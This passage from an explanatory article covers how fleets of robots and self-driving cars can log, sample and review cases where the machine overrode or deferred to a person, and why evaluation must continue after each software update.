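At a 1% rate of wrong deference, a fleet with 10,000 such disputes a day would wrongly defer in 100 of them. Real roads and kitchens will also differ from the test scenes. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue for continuous evaluation, which is already standard for self-driving cars.

For each mismatch, the machine should log what it detected, how confident it was and the sensor data it relied on. It should also log the human's words, control input and, where they have agreed to it, gaze, followed by its own response, the timing and the outcome. The machine should record its estimate before it hears the human's answer, so that investigators can later tell whether it perceived the scene wrongly or weighed the answer badly.

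#### Which cases to review

Overrides deserve the closest review because the machine acted against someone's wishes. But a company that reviews only overrides will miss wrong deferences. If a fleet logs 50 overrides and 2,000 deferences in a month, reviewers could check every override and a random 100 deferences. If three of those 100 were wrong, the fleet probably made about 60 wrong deferences in total.

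Silent failures leave no mismatch in the log. To find them, reviewers also need random samples of ordinary operation and cases where the person braked or pulled the arm away for no recorded reason.

#### Establishing who was right

As with training data, reviewers need independent evidence, such as a later camera frame, another vehicle's recording or a thermometer reading. It helps if they don't know which view was the machine's or what happened next, because knowing about a crash makes a hazard seem more obvious than it was. They also need to be able to answer "can't tell", because otherwise their guesses would be recorded as firm judgments in the statistics and in any later training data.

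Judging an override by its outcome alone can mislead a reviewer. If a car overrides its driver to brake for what it perceives as a cyclist and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or there may have been no cyclist. The reviewer has to establish whether the cyclist was there.

Users' reports aren't enough to show that a system has resolved a mismatch, because a user may be satisfied without noticing that it remains. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), when the requested change was hard to perceive, people tended to believe their commands had worked even if the robot's behaviour hadn't changed. They did notice the failure in a scratching task, where the target was obvious.

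Every software update weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because changing one part of the system can alter how it handles mismatches elsewhere. Developers should rerun the tests before each release and compare the logs from before and after it. Regulators opened a recall query into Waymo after its vehicles' school bus violations continued beyond the update meant to stop them.
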